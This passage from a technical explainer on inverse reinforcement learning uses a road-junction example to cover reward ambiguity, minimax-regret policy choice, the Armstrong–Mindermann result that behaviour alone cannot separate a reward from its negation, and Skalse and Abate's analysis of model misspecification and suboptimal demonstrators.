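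samples to learn the transitions well enough, ignoring other logarithms. The number of states doesn't appear. For small environments without this linear structure, the number is of order $H^3SA(S + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$, where $S$ and $A$ count states and actions. The rates are the same if the expert is suboptimal by an amount within known limits.

A high grade applies only to the old environment, so a reward with a perfect grade can still lead to the wrong road in a new one. The zero reward also gets a perfect grade, and any bad reward gets a good one if the learner scales it down enough, because the difference shrinks with the reward.

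### Choosing a policy when many rewards remain

Suppose the learner has seen an exactly optimal expert choose A and otherwise knows only that the rewards for A, B and C lie between 0 and 1. It comes to a new junction where one road leads to A or C with equal probability and the other leads to B. The first road's expected reward may be higher or lower than B's, and the learner has to choose without asking the expert.

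The learner can plan for the average, or centroid, of all the rewards that remain. If it gives them equal weight, the average reward is 0.75 for A and 0.375 each for B and C. The gamble is worth 0.56 and B is worth 0.375, so the learner gambles. Because expected reward is linear, the best policy for the average reward also has the highest average value across the set. That average does not show how badly the policy could do under any particular reward.

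A more cautious option is to minimize the largest possible loss. The gamble's largest loss is 0.5 compared with going to B, which happens if A and B are worth 1 and C is worth 0. Going to B has a largest loss of 1, which happens if A and C are worth 1 and B is worth 0. The learner can get a smaller largest loss than either by mixing them.

| Policy | Average value | Largest possible loss | Loss under the true reward |
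|---|---|---|---|
| Always gamble | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always go to B | 0.375 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Gamble two thirds of the time | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

With true rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0 for A, B and C, planning for the average reward happens to give the best policy. It does worse if the gamble leads to A only one time in ten and otherwise to C. The gamble still has the higher value under the average reward, at 0.41 against 0.375 for B, but its true value is 0.1 and B's is 0.4. The cautious learner would gamble about 53% of the time and lose 0.16 on average compared with always choosing B. It could calculate in advance that it wouldn't lose more than 0.47.

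A cautious learner must minimize its worst-case loss rather than maximize its worst-case value. The zero reward is in the set, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0, which gives the learner no reason to prefer one road to the other. Picking a reward in the middle of the set doesn't help either. The reward that minimizes the largest possible error for any single place assigns 0.5 to all three places, which discards the one thing the expert's answer revealed.

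Averages also depend on the weights. The weights here are equal because the expert's answer didn't distinguish B from C, but a learner with other reasons to think B is valuable should give more weight to rewards under which it is. The cautious choice doesn't need weights, but it depends on the limits for the rewards and may give up a lot of average value to guard against a very unlikely reward.

### When copying is enough

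If the environment stays the same and the learner can represent the expert's policy, recordings of the expert are enough for the learner to perform about as well. If the policy is too complex to represent but its values are simple, the learner can still perform about as well by asking the expert about the states the learner reaches. An estimate of the reward would not improve either guarantee.

When the environment changes, a learner can still act well without knowing the reward if the expert is available and understands the new roads. It can ask again, and at the rebuilt junction one answer from an exactly optimal expert is enough. But it has to ask after every change, while a learner that knows what the places are worth and has a map can work out the best road without asking. If the expert is no longer available, copying gives the learner no reliable way to adapt.

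The reward also matters if the expert isn't good enough, because the guarantees for behaviour cloning and OVI are relative to the expert. A perfect copy of a noisy expert makes the same mistakes, which a learner that knows the rewards can avoid. The reward matters too if the learner can do something the expert can't, such as use a road that is closed to the expert's vehicle. The expert never takes that road, so the learner needs to know where it leads and what that place is worth.

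## When the expert errs or is wrongly modelled

To learn a reward from behaviour, a learner needs a rule that connects what the expert wants to what the expert does. Exactly optimal and soft-optimal experts follow different rules of this kind, but people follow neither exactly. They misjudge odds, overlook options and put off unpleasant tasks. A learner that assumes the wrong rule may mistake these errors for preferences.

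### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could find out without assuming any rule for how the expert acts on its reward. They describe the expert by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy and captures all the expert's skill and biases. The learner knows the environment and the expert's whole policy $\pi$, and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

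Every reward can be paired with a planner that produces $\pi$, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. For example, an expert who goes to A at the junction may want to reach C but be very bad at getting there.

Without further assumptions, the learner cannot protect itself by acting cautiously either. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss at the junction is 2. The safest policy is to choose at random, which still loses 1.33 if one place is worth 1 and the other two are worth −1. Tom Everitt and co-authors proved in 2017 that for any policy, some reward makes the loss at least half the largest possible.

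One alternative explanation is especially troublesome. For any planner $p$, define its negation by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so the negated planner with the negated reward produces the same behaviour. At the junction, an expert who seeks the highest of 1, 0.4 and 0 acts just like one who seeks the lowest of −1, −0.4 and 0. Both go to A, both go to B if someone closes the road to A, and both prefer an even gamble between A and C to B. No new environment can separate them. But a learner that settles on the second explanation, and then tries to maximise the reward it has inferred, drives to C.

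### Why simplicity does not settle it

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation of the expert's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward gives the expert's policy, so no pair that explains the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself.

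Some absurd pairs come close to this limit. One combines a reward of zero with the planner that always produces $\pi$. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever action $\pi$ takes and 0 for all others with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Both need only a few lines of code on top of the policy. Negating a pair also takes only a few lines, so a sensible explanation and its negation are about equally simple.

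Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language where the right pair takes a single character. The result applies to languages where these basic operations are short. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the explanations people would accept are more complex than the absurd ones. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how far each such choice departs from what the person wants. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that the policy alone does not determine the explanation. The argument about complexity would fail if someone found a short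 theory of human bias, but the negation of that theory would be just as short, so simplicity would not favour the true reward over its opposite.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that it cannot derive from observation. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

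The learner can exclude the negated pair at the junction with only the weak assumption that the expert takes better actions more often than worse ones. The soft-optimal model includes this assumption by requiring $\beta$ to be positive, but it also makes the much stronger assumption that the expert's mistakes have an exact form. In 2019, Rohin Shah and co-authors tried instead to learn the expert's biases from data, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

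A learner can also look at how the expert decides. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls rather than folds in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and believe, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and believe, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. Calling is sensible under both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

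Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether she relies on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But they would also need to know what each part of the procedure represents, which is hard to establish for a human brain. It would be easier to show Alice Bob's cards and watch her next choice, but interpreting that choice requires assuming that she acts sensibly on what she sees.

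### Which errors are harmless

In practice a learner adopts some model of the expert and hopes that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate work out how wrong the model can be in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let $f$ be the rule the learner assumes and $g$ the rule the expert actually follows. The expert has the true reward $R^*$ and shows the policy $g(R^*)$, and the learner picks a reward $R_H$ with $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. Given a standard for when two rewards count as equivalent, $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if

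1. $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$ implies that $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent, so the learner's reward is as good as the true one;
2. $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, so the learner never sees behaviour it considers impossible;
3. $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ implies that $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were right;
4. $f$ and $g$ differ.

A second definition replaces equivalence with a distance of at most $\epsilon$ between the rewards.

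If $f$ meets the third condition, it is robust to $g$ exactly when $g(R) = f(t(R))$ for some function $t$ that maps every reward to an equivalent one. A wrong model is therefore harmless if the real expert acts as the assumed expert would under an equivalent reward.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Two rewards are equivalent under the stricter standard if they rank all policies in the same order in the given environment, and under the looser one if they have the same optimal policies there.

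| Learner's model of the expert | Errors that preserve the order of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal, using the ordinary $Q^*$ | A wrong $\beta$ and nothing else | Any error, if the expert takes every action sometimes and exactly the best actions most often |
| Soft-optimal, with a bonus for randomness | A wrong $\beta$ and nothing else | No simple description |
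| Exactly optimal | None | None |

The noisy models tolerate some errors because the expert's choices also reveal the scale of the reward. A mistake about scale is harmless by these standards because scale doesn't affect which policy is best. An exactly optimal expert reveals only which actions are optimal, and any error changes that information.

Suppose the turning to B is easy to miss, and the expert goes to A 60% of the time, to B 10% and to C 30%. A learner that assumes a soft-optimal expert with $\beta = 5$ infers that A is worth 0.36 more than B and 0.14 more than C. It correctly goes to A, but it ranks C above B, so if someone closes the road to A, it will go to C and lose 0.4.

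### When the inverse temperature is wrong

With $\beta = 5$, the log ratio of the expert's trips to A and B is 3, and dividing it by 5 gives the true gap of 0.6. A learner that assumes $\beta = 10$ divides by 10 and infers a gap of 0.3. It also halves the gap between A and C, so it still ranks the places correctly and chooses correctly between any two gambles.

Now someone introduces a toll of 0.4 on the road to A, and the learner knows its size.

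| | A minus B without the toll | A minus B with the toll | Choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.6 | 0.2 | A | 0 |
| Learner's reward | 0.3 | −0.1 | B | 0.2 |

The learner makes this mistake for any toll between 0.3 and 0.6. If it errs in the other direction and assumes $\beta$ is 5 when it is 10, it infers a gap of 1.2 and pays tolls of up to 1.2 to reach A, even though no toll above 0.6 is worth paying.

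This is consistent with the theorem, which treats rescaled rewards as equivalent. They stop being equivalent once the learner adds a known cost, as Amin and colleagues found for task rewards.

### Small errors that can do great harm

Errors about the environment are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between rewards with a distance that runs from 0, for rewards that order all policies alike, to 1, for opposite rewards. If the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities, none of the three models in the table guarantees a distance below 0.5, however small the error. (For the discount factor, this assumes that actions make some difference to where the expert goes.)

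The cause is potential shaping. Suppose the expert cares only about the choice of road, with rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0, and uses a discount factor of 0.89, while the learner assumes 0.9. A reward of −89 for choosing road 1 and 100 for arriving at A fits perfectly, because $-89 + 0.9 \times 100 = 1$. With the correct discount factor, the total is $-89 + 0.89 \times 100 = 0$, so B looks better. A learner that keeps using 0.9 at this junction still goes to A, because the errors in its reward and discount factor cancel. If someone corrects the discount factor but keeps the learned reward, the learner goes to B and loses 0.6 in reward.

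A wrong model of the transitions can do the same. If road 1 leads to C once in a thousand trips and the learner thinks it never does, then under the learner's model the reward for taking road 1 and arriving at C could be anything. If that reward is −1,000, it cancels the road's whole advantage.

Both examples depend on rewards far larger than the true ones. If the learner considers only rewards between −1 and 1, the wrong discount factor changes the comparison between two roads by at most 0.02. The theorems describe the worst reward that fits, and a learner that prefers small rewards may do much better.

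Skalse and Abate also ask whether a nearly correct policy leads to a nearly correct reward. This matters even with a perfect model, because the learner has to estimate the policy from samples. A policy error of up to $\delta$ leads to a reward error of at most $\epsilon$ exactly when rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart always produce policies more than $\delta$ apart. Neither soft-optimal model meets this condition for any $\epsilon$ below 1. With $\beta = 5$ and rewards of 0.01, 0.004 and 0, the expert goes to A 34.2% of the time. With the opposite rewards, it goes there 32.4% of the time, so a small sampling error can reverse the inferred reward.

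The distance does not depend on scale, so this counts as a complete failure, although confusing the two rewards lowers the reward earned per trip by at most 0.01. The proof relies on rewards close to zero, and Skalse and Abate suggest excluding them.

A learner can also be wrong about the expert's options. If the road to A is closed to the expert's vehicle and the learner doesn't know this, it may conclude from the expert's trips to B that B is better than A. Rachel Freedman and co-authors found in 2020 that errors of this kind can be catastrophic. Chan and co-authors got more encouraging results in 2021, in experiments with several models from behavioural psychology. A wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model reduced them.

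### What imperfect experts can still guarantee

Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees for choosing among environments to an expert who is soft-optimal for a slightly wrong reward. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ be the most that this expert loses, under the true reward, in any environment on the learner's list. After the warm-up, the learner's suboptimality in each environment is at most of the order

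$$g_k(P)\,\beta_k^2 + \varepsilon_{\text{mis}},$$

where $g_k(P)$ is the information gain and $\beta_k^2$ is the squared radius of the confidence region for the weights (not the inverse temperature). More demonstrations shrink the first term, but the second remains. The learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour would.

If the learner assumes the wrong inverse temperature, the bound on $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ grows with the square of the relative error. This result covers only small mismatches. At the junction, if the learner assumes 10, the true value must lie between about 9.3 and 10.7, so the guarantee doesn't cover an expert with a value of 5. The guarantee also doesn't cover the toll, because it applies to changes in the dynamics, not to the addition of a known cost.

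Another approach avoids modelling the expert's mistakes and only limits their total cost. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. Each comes with a declared limit $\epsilon^k$ on suboptimality. A reward $r$ is feasible if every demonstrator stays within that limit:

$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d - r\cdot d^k \leq \epsilon^k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

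where $d^k$ is the occupancy of demonstrator $k$ and the maximum runs over all policies. Rewards are nonnegative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale.

On this scale, places A, B and C are worth 0.71, 0.29 and 0. Suppose a demonstrator goes to A 90% of the time and to C 10%, which loses 0.071, and the declared limit on this loss is 0.08. Always going to A then loses less than 0.09 under every feasible reward, and the learner can work this out without a theory of why the demonstrator sometimes goes to C.

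Kim and colleagues prove that if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and the limits are small, the feasible set comes close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give. It can also come close without a near-optimal demonstrator, but the limits then have to be fairly exact, because under every badly wrong reward some demonstrator must exceed a limit that it nearly reaches under a correct reward.

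A new demonstrator is useful mainly when it visits state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators did not. If the earlier demonstrators visited $N$ pairs, a reward spread evenly over those pairs makes all of them optimal. A new demonstrator that spends a share $\alpha$ of its time elsewhere loses $\alpha/N$ under that reward, so a declared limit on its loss rules out the reward if the limit is below $\alpha/N$. With 50 pairs and a share of 20%, the limit has to be below 0.004.

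Kim and colleagues also construct data on which their own bound becomes arbitrarily small but two common methods keep a constant error. One method gives each demonstrator a separate inverse temperature, and the other learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. Methods that fit a probability model tend to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

The approach's weakness is that it relies on truthful limits. If the declared limit in the example were 0.05, the learner would rule out the true reward. It would get no warning, because a constant reward satisfies every limit, so the feasible set is never empty.

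### Whether more queries would reveal the mistake

More queries of the same kind in the same environment cannot reveal that the noise model is wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that every policy that takes each action with positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. The behaviour of the expert who often misses the turning to B therefore fits the model perfectly, and more data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong ranking.

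A second environment can expose this error because one reward has to explain both policies. The expert went to C three times as often as to B, so the soft-optimal model predicts the same ratio when the road to A is closed. If the turning to B is easier to see when only two roads are open, the expert may go to B 88% of the time rather than 25%. No single reward then fits both junctions, so the learner can tell that some part of its model is wrong, but not which part.

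This test cannot detect a wrong inverse temperature, because the rescaled reward fits in every environment. The toll makes the error detectable. With $\beta = 5$, the expert goes to A about 2.7 times as often as to B when the toll is in force. The learner that assumes $\beta = 10$ predicts a ratio of only 0.37, and about a dozen trips would usually show that this is wrong. The learner can then estimate $\beta$ by dividing the drop in the logarithm of the ratio, from 3 to 1, by the toll of 0.4, which gives 5.

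The toll also lets the learner distinguish the reward from its negation, because an expert who sought the lowest total reward would go to A more often after the toll. But this test depends on the normative assumption that the toll is a cost to the expert, and that it is as large as the learner thinks. If an employer secretly pays half of it, the logarithm falls only from 3 to 2. The learner then estimates $\beta$ at 2.5 and the gap between A and B at 1.2, twice its true size.

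The learner can similarly check one kind of feedback against another. If noisy stop signals indicate a gap of 0.6 between A and B but the expert's choices indicate 0.3, the learner has misjudged the noise in at least one of the two and needs other evidence to find out which.

The learner could also ask the expert which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this is enough, because people's judgements of their own rationality are unstable. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also affect what people say they value.
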